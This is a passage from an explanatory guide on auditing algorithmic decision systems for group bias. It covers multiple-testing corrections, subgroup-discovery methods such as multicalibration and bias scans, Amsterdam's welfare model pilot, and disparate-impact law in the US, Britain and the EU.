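An audit of the whole population is no substitute for measuring each group separately. In deVadoss's example, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases, and 2% of the time for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 2.13%, well below the 5% limit. The system passes an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time, and it almost always passes an audit of 1,600. More data makes approval more likely because the overall rate is acceptable, even though the failure rate for the small group is three times the limit.

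The auditor needs to divide by m only when sampling from everyone at random. An auditor who can pick out the group's records needs just the 312 cases. This is a practical reason to record group membership, since without it the auditor cannot sample the group directly.

### Testing many groups at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no gap. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a system that treats everyone alike has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Sex, ethnicity, age and disability can easily define 359 groups and combinations, and testing them all on the same system would produce about 18 false alarms on average.

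The simplest remedy is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is 0.005 or less. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%.

The **Benjamini-Hochberg procedure** is more lenient. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5%. The auditor then finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and flags that group and every group above it. In this example, an auditor has tested ten groups:

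| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged without correction | Flagged by Bonferroni | Flagged by Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | Above 0.20 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No | No |

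The third p-value is above its own limit, but the procedure still flags that group because the fifth is within its limit.

Benjamini-Hochberg allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all flags to 5%. It suits an auditor who is listing groups to investigate. Bonferroni is better when a single false alarm would do serious damage, such as when the auditor is about to accuse a company publicly. Bonferroni's guarantee also holds when groups overlap, as "women" and "women over 55" do, while the standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways.

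Either correction makes real gaps harder to find. With a Bonferroni correction for 359 tests, the auditor would need about 1,900 people in each group, up from 680, to distinguish 10% from 15%. This is a good reason to choose a short list of groups in advance. The auditor also has to count every test, including those that found no significant gap and that the published audit leaves out.

### Partial pooling

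Suppose the fraud system wrongly flags 5 of the 20 honest claimants in a small group (25%), compared with 8.2% of all honest claimants. The group's true rate is probably lower than 25%, because the most extreme results in a long list of small groups tend to be partly due to chance.

**Partial pooling** corrects for this by moving each group's rate towards the overall rate. The new estimate is

w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the overall rate)

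where w = V / (V + p × (1 − p) / n). Here p is the overall rate, n is the number of people in the group, and V is the variance of the true rates across groups. The auditor estimates V by measuring how much the groups' rates vary and subtracting the variation that chance would produce.

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, V is 0.0009. For the group of 20, w is 0.19, so the estimate moves most of the way to the average, falling from 25% to 11.4%. For a group of 2,000 with the same measured rate, w is 0.96 and the estimate falls only to 24.3%.

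Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average across all groups, but it understates the harm to a small group that the system treats badly. If the true rate for the 20 claimants is 25%, pooling hides more than four-fifths of the gap. It changes the estimates most for the smallest groups, which are often the ones an auditor is most worried about.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian methods, which include partial pooling, may give better estimates than raw rates, but objects that they don't support the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. An auditor can reasonably use pooled estimates to decide which groups to examine first, as long as the audit also gives each group's raw count and interval.

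### Certifying and flagging

An auditor with a list of groups may want to certify that no group's error rate exceeds the average by more than a tolerated amount, or to flag the groups whose rates do. These tasks need different evidence, as Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, explain. In this example, the tolerated gap is 5 percentage points:

| Group | Measured gap | Range for the true gap | Result |
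|---|---|---|---|
| Older claimants | 1 point | −1 to 3 | Certified |
| Tenants | 9 points | 6 to 12 | Flagged |
| Disabled tenants | 4 points | −6 to 14 | Neither |

The measured gap for disabled tenants is within the tolerance, but the data are also consistent with a gap of 14 points. If auditors had to classify the system as either fair or unfair to each group, they would have to guess for disabled tenants.

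To certify groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a range for each group's gap, with 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct at once. They use the bootstrap, which creates many new datasets by drawing records at random from the audit's data, with replacement. In each new dataset, they calculate how far every group's gap differs from its original value and record the largest difference. Gaps in small groups vary so much that a single margin would be too wide to be useful for the other groups, so they scale the margin to the size of the group.

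For flagging, they limit only the expected share of flags that are false, because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate. They tried this on 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and divided the defendants into 58 subgroups by race, sex and age. The method flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and kept the expected share of false flags to 10%.

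*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a faster alternative to bootstrapping. The method tests a supposed gap by calculating how much one would have to reweight the records to fit it. If only drastic reweighting would do, the gap is implausible. In the paper's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true gap 95% of the time did so 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 records, a simplified version took about two seconds to run a test that took the bootstrap 50 minutes, though its intervals were slightly less reliable. However, Tang and colleagues compared their method with the first of two procedures in Cherian and Candès's paper, which replaces that procedure with one that works better for small groups.

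The more serious problem is that Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair whenever the data do not rule out a gap of zero. By that standard, the result for disabled tenants in the table would pass, and so would the employer that selected 20 of 40 people from one group and 15 of 40 from another. The less data a company collects, the wider its intervals are and the more easily it gets the certificate. Under Cherian and Candès's definition, a company with too little data can't certify anything, so it has a reason to collect more. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* also favours measures that reward companies for gathering data.

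Tang and colleagues' COMPAS result shows how much an interval depends on which sampling errors it includes. They found that the tool's precision was between 1.8 and 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The width of that interval matches the sampling error for the 2,174 Black defendants alone, as if the rate for white defendants, which comes from only 854 people, were known exactly. Including the error in both rates gives an interval from about zero to 7.7 points, which makes chance a much more plausible explanation for the gap than the published interval does.

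### When another model would give another gap

Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. A gap that an auditor finds may therefore be specific to the model the developer happened to choose.

Adu Bonsu looked for patient groups on which models disagree. The models predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and the test data covered 50,650 admissions and 158 subgroups. The study mainly compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with logistic regression, a simpler and older method. For each subgroup, it compared the models' AUC, a measure of how well they ranked patients by risk.

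The difference clearly exceeded 0.05 in nine subgroups, eight of which consisted of patients with heart conditions. Only one of the nine, heart patients as a whole, was large enough for a reliable result. Across the study, 75% of groups defined by one trait had enough patients, compared with 31% of those defined by two traits and none of those defined by three.

The random forest had an overall AUC of 0.802 and logistic regression 0.753, a difference more than twice the study's tolerance of 0.02, so some of the disagreement may simply reflect that one model was better. When Adu Bonsu added three more models, at least one pair differed by more than 0.05 in 67 of the 158 subgroups, but only one of the three added models was within the tolerance.

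The ranking of subgroups was also unstable. Subgroups' ranks in one part of the data were almost uncorrelated (0.03) with the size of the models' disagreement in another part. A hospital that used such a ranking to pick its five most vulnerable groups might get a different five from next year's patients.

### From test data to live use: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Confidence intervals account for chance, but they assume that the people in the audit resemble those the system will later assess. Amsterdam ran into problems with that assumption when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city shared its code with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran the newsroom's tests on data that privacy law barred the city from sharing.

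Amsterdam took more care than most organisations with its welfare model. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality, sex and age, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. It judged fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged.

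The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. Among applications that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared in the test data, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

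In the summer of 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on live applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, test data | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

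The model also led to more investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

One known difference between the test and the pilot is the base rate. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was therefore too low for live use, which would explain the extra investigations.

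A gap can also appear when the share of cases that deserve investigation changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 60% of one group's test cases deserve investigation, and the model flags 30% of the rest. In another group, 40% deserve investigation, and the model flags 20% of the rest. The model wrongly flags 12% of each group, so it passes the city's test. If only 7% of cases in each group deserve investigation in live use, the model at these rates wrongly flags about 28% of the first group and 19% of the second.

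This probably does not explain the reversal in Amsterdam. The published rates imply that in the first test, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants' cases deserved investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants' cases. If both shares had fallen to the same low level in the pilot, non-Dutch applicants would have fared worse, but they fared better.

Chance may have contributed to the gap, since the pilot lasted only a few months. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of men and 17% of women, about the difference the city found, an audit would need roughly 2,300 of each to detect it reliably. The applicants may also have changed since 2021. The city could not check whether its caseworkers would have shown the same pattern, because the model replaced them during the pilot. Having both assess the same applications would have allowed that comparison.

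The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city reached that conclusion before the pilot.

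## How are harmed subgroups found that nobody listed in advance?

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and decides them like this:

| | Women approved | Men approved | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Ethnic majority | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can refuse every minority woman and every majority man and still have equal approval rates by sex and by ethnicity. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

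Two yes-or-no traits divide people into only four subgroups, but 30 traits produce more than a billion possible combinations. An auditor who checks a short list of combinations may miss a harmed subgroup, so several research teams have built methods that search for these subgroups automatically.

The pattern also appears in models that nobody designed to be unfair. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained models on four datasets to predict outcomes such as passing the bar exam or earning at least $50,000. Even when they equalised false positive rates for each protected trait separately, the rates often still differed between groups defined by combinations of traits.

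### Training a second model to find the worst group

Kearns and colleagues start by choosing a family of subgroups, each defined by a simple rule about protected traits. A rule might pick out disabled women over 55, or give points for several traits and include everyone above a cut-off. The family needs a limit because otherwise the people any system got wrong would count as a harmed subgroup, and an auditor would learn nothing by finding them.

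The auditor then needs a way to rank the gaps. For false positives, the measure is

(the subgroup's members without the predicted outcome, as a share of everyone) × (the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate)

The invented fraud check wrongly flags 720 of 8,800 honest claimants, or 8.2%. Suppose 100 of the 8,800 belong to a small subgroup, and the check wrongly flags 60 of them.

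| | Honest members, as a share of all claims | False positive rate | Gap from 8.2% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 16% | 15% | 6.8 points | 0.011 |
| Small subgroup | 1% | 60% | 51.8 points | 0.005 |

By this measure, group B is the bigger problem, although an honest claimant in the small subgroup is four times as likely to be flagged. Kearns and colleagues weight by size because rates in small groups are unreliable, but this can make the audit miss harm to small minorities altogether. If the auditor tolerates a product of up to 0.01, the system passes for the small subgroup even if it wrongly flags all 100 honest members.

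To find the largest product without checking every subgroup, the auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected traits alone. If the decisions are unrelated to those traits, the second model can't predict them better than guessing would. In the lender's case, guessing gets half of the decisions right, while the rule "refuse minority women and approve everyone else" gets 75% right, which points to minority women as a group that the lender treats differently. For false positives, the auditor trains the second model only on people without the predicted outcome. The auditor doesn't need the system's code or its other inputs for any of this.

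Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for harmed subgroups is as hard as the learning-theory problem of finding a simple rule that predicts slightly better than chance when no rule predicts perfectly. Under standard assumptions about computation, no method can do this search quickly for every dataset, even if the subgroups are just combinations of yes-or-no traits. Real datasets are rarely that hard, and good rules can often be found with ordinary methods such as linear regression, which Kearns and colleagues used in their experiments.

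That shortcut can miss harm that depends on a combination of traits. A linear regression adds up the separate effects of each trait, and in the lender's table neither sex nor ethnicity has any effect by itself. The regression would predict a 50% chance of approval for everyone unless the auditor added a term for the combination. A harmed subgroup may therefore exist even if this method finds none.

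Developers can also use the auditor during training, by penalising the model for each harmed subgroup the auditor finds. Kearns and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts which of 1,994 US communities have high rates of violent crime. The model's error rate was about 12% when they tolerated a product of 0.025 and 21% when they removed every gap the auditor could find. Always predicting a low rate would have been wrong for 30% of the communities.

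### Correcting the scores, one subgroup at a time

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, search for subgroups whose scores are wrong instead of subgroups with unequal error rates. They call a set of scores **multicalibrated** for a collection of subgroups if, for every subgroup S in the collection and every score v,

the average true probability among members of S with score v is within α of v

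where α is a small tolerance. (The full definition also lets the auditor ignore up to a share α of each subgroup.) The subgroups can overlap, and they need not involve protected traits.

In the invented fraud check, 240 of group B's claims have a score of 40%, and 96 of them are fraudulent, so the score is right for the group as a whole. Now suppose that 100 of these claims come from people who recently moved house, and only 20 of those are fraudulent. The correction works like this:

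1. The search finds that group B's recent movers have a score of 40% but a fraud rate of 20%.
2. It lowers their scores by 20 points. They are now below the threshold of 30%, so the system stops flagging them.
3. The other 140 claims still have a score of 40%, but 76 of them, or 54%, are fraudulent. On the next pass, the search raises their scores to 54%.
4. The search continues until no subgroup in the collection is off by more than the tolerance.

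Each exact correction reduces the scores' total squared error by the number of claims times the square of the change. For the recent movers, that is 100 × 0.2², or 4. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. In this case, the process cuts group B's false positive rate from 15% to 10%, but the agency also misses 20 more frauds.

Multicalibration does not make error rates equal across groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. If nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry, the forecasts could hardly have been better. Yet the dry days were given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and 20% in the second. The comparison is less reassuring for an honest claimant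 who has to wait for her money because she was given a high risk score.

Multicalibration loses almost no accuracy, which is an advantage over equalising error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that when it changes a model's scores a lot, the scores become more accurate. But it does not correct biased labels. If officials recorded honest mistakes as fraud, multicalibration would move the scores towards those false records.

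The method also needs a minimum subgroup size, which limits it more than the number of subgroups does. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues derived a bound under which halving that minimum nearly triples the data required, while squaring the number of subgroups only about doubles it.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe *MCGrad*, a method that Meta uses in hundreds of models. They argue that few companies adopted earlier methods partly because practitioners struggled to specify which groups to protect. MCGrad needs only a list of traits, such as age and country. It repeatedly trains decision trees on those traits and the current scores to correct the scores wherever they are inaccurate, and stops when they no longer improve on records held back from training. In live trials on 27 models, it significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method on 24. That is good evidence that the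 method works at scale, but the trials measured predictive performance, not harm to protected groups. MCGrad also doesn't give an auditor a list of the people whom the old scores disadvantaged.

### Scanning COMPAS for a subgroup with a description

Bias scans describe the harmed group. The first one, in Zhang and Neill's *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016), searched for the subgroup whose outcomes differed most from its predicted risks. In the data behind the COMPAS dispute, it found no significant bias by race, but it did find that in half of COMPAS's risk groups, the scores significantly overestimated the risk of women arrested for misdemeanours, which are less serious than felonies.

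Boxer and colleagues extended this into the Conditional Bias Scan, which compares members of a protected group with similar people outside it.

1. The auditor picks a protected group and an error measure, such as Black defendants and false positives. For false positives, the scan keeps only people who did not reoffend.
2. A model estimates how likely each Black defendant would be to get a high-risk label if race made no difference. It learns this from the other defendants, with more weight on those whose recorded traits resemble those of Black defendants.
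3. The scan searches for the subgroup of Black defendants whose actual labels most exceed these estimates. It takes one trait at a time, keeps the set of values that gives the highest score, and moves to the next trait until the score stops rising. It then restarts from random subgroups in case the first search got stuck.
4. To see whether chance could explain the result, the auditor repeats the whole search on data in which membership of the protected group makes no difference, and compares the highest scores.

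The score in the third step measures how much better the data fit a model in which the subgroup's odds of a label are multiplied by some factor q. Write I for a person's actual label (1 or 0) and e for the estimated probability. The score is the largest value, over all q, of

the sum over the subgroup of [I × ln(q) − ln(q × e − e + 1)]

If the estimate is 20% for each of 100 people and 40 of them get the label, the best q is 2.67 and the score is 10.5. If 4 of 10 people get the label, with the same 20% estimate, the score is 1.05. Bias scans therefore favour large subgroups too, although the size of the gap also matters.

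A mathematical shortcut makes the scan fast. A trait with ten values has 1,023 possible sets of values, but the scan has to check at most 19 of them to find the best one.

In the COMPAS data, the scan for false positives picked out Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, 44% of Black defendants and 19% of others got a high-risk label, compared with 42% and 20% for both sexes together. This adds only a little to what ProPublica had found. A scan for calibration by age gave a more surprising result. Among men with no more than five prior offences, those aged 25 and over reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores, although the scores were well calibrated for the two age groups overall.

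The scan also found a high false positive rate among defendants under 25 arrested for felonies. This is weaker evidence of bias because younger defendants reoffended more often (56% against 46%), and unequal base rates tend to produce unequal false positive rates. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) tested scans on COMPAS data with a bias planted in one subgroup. When the bias was subtle, a scan for error-rate differences alone often picked other subgroups, whose error rates differed because their base rates did. A scan that discounted part of each gap to account for base rates was more accurate, but one that discounted too much missed the planted bias.

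Boxer and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 partly artificial datasets, and their scan located the planted bias more accurately than the auditor built by Kearns and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favours the scan, because Boxer and colleagues planted the bias in subgroups defined by sets of trait values, the same kind of subgroup the scan searches for.

### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

All of these methods need recorded traits. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for groups without using any. They used 223,228 chest X-rays and a model they had trained to detect an enlarged heart.

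The researchers ran each image through CLIP, a general-purpose model that turns pictures into lists of numbers, and combined the result with the heart model's prediction. A clustering program then sorted similar images into 15 groups. The researchers formed the groups using 22,263 images, assigned another 22,281 to them, and measured errors only on the second set. They compared each group with all the other images and corrected for the number of tests.

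| | 15 discovered groups | Groups defined by recorded traits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |

The discovered groups have much larger gaps, partly because the clustering used the model's predictions to form them. In the worst group, the model classified nearly every image as showing an enlarged heart, and it was right about 61% of them. Because it classified so many images this way, it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts there but cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. The clustering had mostly gathered the model's positive predictions, so the group's results reflect the model's precision more than a type of patient.

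In a group associated with men of high body mass, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts (interval from about zero to 20%), compared with 47% for all patients. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

The researchers described each group by the recorded traits that were unusually common in it. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. One group with 76% accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on sick patients and its accuracy on healthy ones. There were only 200 pacemaker images, so the gain could be due to chance. Other groups had no clear description. Two had similar recorded traits,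 yet the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

The researchers also tested the method on groups they created by adding two artificial marks to the images, a vertical line and a hospital tag. They trained a model on data in which both marks were more common among sick patients. The clustering separated all four combinations of marks, while an audit that used only one of the marks missed the largest gaps. Because the marks were designed to have strong effects, the test shows that the method can find obvious hidden groups, but not whether it can find subtle ones.

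The choice of software affected which patient groups were identified. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical data, the gaps were about as large, but the groups changed. One new group consisted of older patients, for whom the model detected 17% of enlarged hearts, and none of the new groups was linked to high body mass. An auditor who ran only one version would have warned the hospital about different patients depending on which version they ran.

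### Testing on people the search has not seen

A search always returns a worst subgroup, even when the system treats everyone alike and the gap is due to chance. The usual corrections for multiple testing help when the auditor can count the tests, but counting them is difficult when each step of the search depends on earlier results.

The safest way to check a subgroup found by searching is to test it on records the search didn't use. The auditor searches half of the records, writes down the rule that defines the worst subgroup, and tests only that rule on the other half. Suppose a system wrongly flags 8% of all honest claimants, and the search finds a subgroup with a rate of 20%. If the subgroup's true rate is 8%, a sample of 50 honest claimants from the second half will include 8 or more wrong flags only 4% of the time. If its true rate is 20%, the sample will include 8 or more 81% of the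 time. The gap between the subgroup and the overall rate will usually be smaller in the second half, because the search favours subgroups whose rates were raised by chance in the first. The auditor should therefore report the gap from the second half.

A search can find gaps that are accidents of one sample, and the published methods handle this problem differently. Kearns and colleagues searched the same records they had trained their models on, because they wanted to know whether the method worked, not whether its findings would hold elsewhere. The Conditional Bias Scan repeats its search to guard against false alarms, but this doesn't correct an exaggerated gap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make it harder for their algorithm to fit accidents in the sample by adding random noise to the answers it gets from the data, and by withholding an answer when the current score is already close to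 it. Bissoto and colleagues used separate images, but from the same dataset, so their groups might not reappear at another hospital.

Splitting the records makes small subgroups even smaller, and some are too small for any gap to be convincing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to be statistically significant. For example, if a system refuses half of all applicants, a group of four will all be refused by chance 6% of the time. An auditor who used a Bonferroni correction for 359 groups would need 13 refusals out of 13 for a group's result to be significant.

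### A list or a search?

A list made in advance protects small minorities better. An auditor who has promised to report on deaf claimants must do so even if there are only 60 of them, and can draw extra records or interview people if that is too few. A list also makes it harder to choose a convenient comparison after seeing the results. Roy and colleagues, for example, chose in advance the one measure that determines whether their clinical audit flags a model, and treated the others as descriptive.

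A search is easier to manipulate. A company that wants a favorable result can choose a narrow family of rules, a high minimum group size or a weak second model, and then truthfully report that it found no harmed subgroups. An auditor should therefore publish these settings with the result.

The best argument for searching the data for harmed subgroups is that a list made in advance includes only the groups someone thought of. ProPublica and Northpointe argued about racial bias in COMPAS risk scores, but the scores also overestimated the risk of many women arrested for misdemeanours. A search can also use whatever traits an agency has recorded, which helps when the agency never asked about ethnicity.

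A discovered subgroup may not match any protected characteristic. Patients X-rayed from the same angle share no such characteristic, but a missed diagnosis still harms them, and the hospital can take another image without needing a legal reason. The auditor should still check who is in the group, because a subgroup defined by pacemakers or recent house moves could consist mostly of older people or of one ethnic minority. A group that nobody can describe is harder to help. A hospital can send its members to a specialist but can't tell them what they have in common, and they are unlikely to complain about a disadvantage they don't know they share.

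With enough records, an auditor can test the listed groups and also search for others. If there are no fresh records to confirm what the search finds, the auditor should present a discovered subgroup as a lead to investigate, not as evidence of harm.

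## What makes an adverse impact unlawful, and which audits do laws now require?

An employer whose screening system selects far fewer women than men has not necessarily broken the law, even if an auditor has confirmed the gap on fresh records. US, British and EU law all let the employer justify the gap, but they differ on how strong the justification must be and who has to prove what. Few laws require anyone to measure such gaps.

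### The three steps of a US case

Disparate impact entered US employment law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required workers outside its lowest-paid department to have a high-school diploma or pass general aptitude tests. In that state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The Supreme Court left in place a finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate, but ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

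In 1989 the court made such cases harder to win. *Wards Cove* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery whose cannery workers were mostly not white, while workers in its other jobs mostly were. The court held that workers must identify the specific practice that caused a gap, and that they also carry the burden of persuading the court about the employer's justification. Congress overrode the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the first. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion that now attacks this area of law, sets out the resulting procedure:

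1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less impact.

An auditor supplies the evidence for the first step: selection rates and a test of whether the difference between them could be due to chance. The claimant must also identify the specific practice that causes the difference, but the 1991 Act allows an exception if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for a model that combines hundreds of features into one score.

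An employer can't excuse a biased stage of its selection process by pointing to a balanced final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue.

For the second step, employers usually rely on a validity study. The federal guidelines of 1978, which also contain the four-fifths rule, accept three kinds of evidence. An employer can show that scores predict performance at work, that the test is a sample of the job (such as a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job requires. The first kind suits a predictive system best, but it is weak evidence if the performance ratings the model predicts are biased.

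### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Similarly accurate models can have different gaps between groups, so an auditor can investigate the third step in practice. The auditor first specifies the organisation's aim, how to measure it, and how much performance the organisation could reasonably give up. The developer then retrains the model with different features, settings or target outcomes, and the auditor compares the results on records that the models haven't seen. The best candidate needs another test on fresh data.

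Suppose the invented benefits agency can afford to check 1,440 claims, as it does now, and tries three other models:

| Model | Frauds caught, out of 1,200 | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Group B's flag rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 720 | 960 (12%) | 480 (24%) | 2.0 |
| New settings | 726 | 1,000 (12.5%) | 440 (22%) | 1.76 |
| Changes of address left out | 714 | 1,040 (13%) | 400 (20%) | 1.54 |
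| Equal flag rates | 620 | 1,152 (14.4%) | 288 (14.4%) | 1.0 |

The model with new settings catches more fraud and has a smaller gap, so the agency has no obvious reason to keep the current one. The model that leaves out changes of address spares 80 claims in group B from being flagged but misses six more frauds than the current model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the two models disagree about 60 of the frauds, and the current model catches 33 of those while the other catches 27, equally good models would split at least that unevenly about half the time. The model with equal flag rates misses 100 more frauds, about one in seven of those the agency now catches, so the agency could reasonably reject it.

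The 1991 Act forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex, so US employers can't simply lower the pass mark for one group. They can still use those characteristics to measure a model's results. Since the third step depends on the employer refusing an alternative, an employer that changes nothing after an audit identifies a better model is in a difficult position.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

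Britain's Equality Act allows a practice that disadvantages a group only if the organisation can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The EU's equality directives have nearly the same test, but require the means to be "appropriate and necessary". Neither sets a numerical threshold like four-fifths.

The main difference from US law is that a British or European organisation has to show that its practice was reasonably necessary, which is hard to do if a less harmful one would have worked. In the United States, the claimant has to find the less harmful alternative. An agency that never looked for another model would therefore have a weaker case in Britain than in the United States.

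The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2015 to a Bulgarian electricity company. To stop people tampering with meters, the company had put them six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma brought the complaint. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether other measures would have achieved it.

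Claimants in Britain don't have to explain why a gap exists, which helps when nobody understands how a model reaches its scores. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills assessment to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and no one knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the assessment was linked to the disadvantage, but not why. The employer could still try to justify the assessment.

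The laws also cover different decisions. The Equality Act applies to public functions, so it would cover the invented agency's fraud checks. EU law on race covers social protection, housing and services as well as work, but the directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only work. In the United States, the Constitution forbids discrimination by government only when it is intentional, and a 2001 Supreme Court ruling stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact under the civil rights law on federally funded programmes. A US claimant might therefore have no federal case over a racial gap that the agency would have to justify in a British court.

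### What the US government has changed

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". From 30 September 2025, the EEOC no longer investigated complaints based only on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its employment guidelines were unconstitutional.

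The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates hiring by federal agencies, acted on that opinion in July by removing the guidelines from its regulations. It kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The rule took effect on 31 July but, as NT Lakis points out in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, changed little for private employers at first because the EEOC's version of the guidelines was still valid.

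The EEOC sent its own rescission to the White House for review in October 2026. It had planned to publish the final rule in November and put it into effect in January 2027, though National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) cautions that such dates are aspirational. The rescission would remove an official method of proving that a test is valid, but employers could still be sued over their tests and could be less certain how to defend them.

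How far an agency can go depends on where the liability comes from.

| Area | Basis for disparate impact liability | Federal change |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 | EEOC stopped enforcing it and plans to rescind the guidelines |
| Housing | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its regulations |
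| Lending | A regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer bureau removed it from 21 July 2026 |
| Federally funded programmes | Agency regulations under Title VI | Justice and Education Departments rescinded theirs |

An agency can repeal its own guidance, but only Congress can amend a statute. The Supreme Court can still reinterpret a statute or strike it down.

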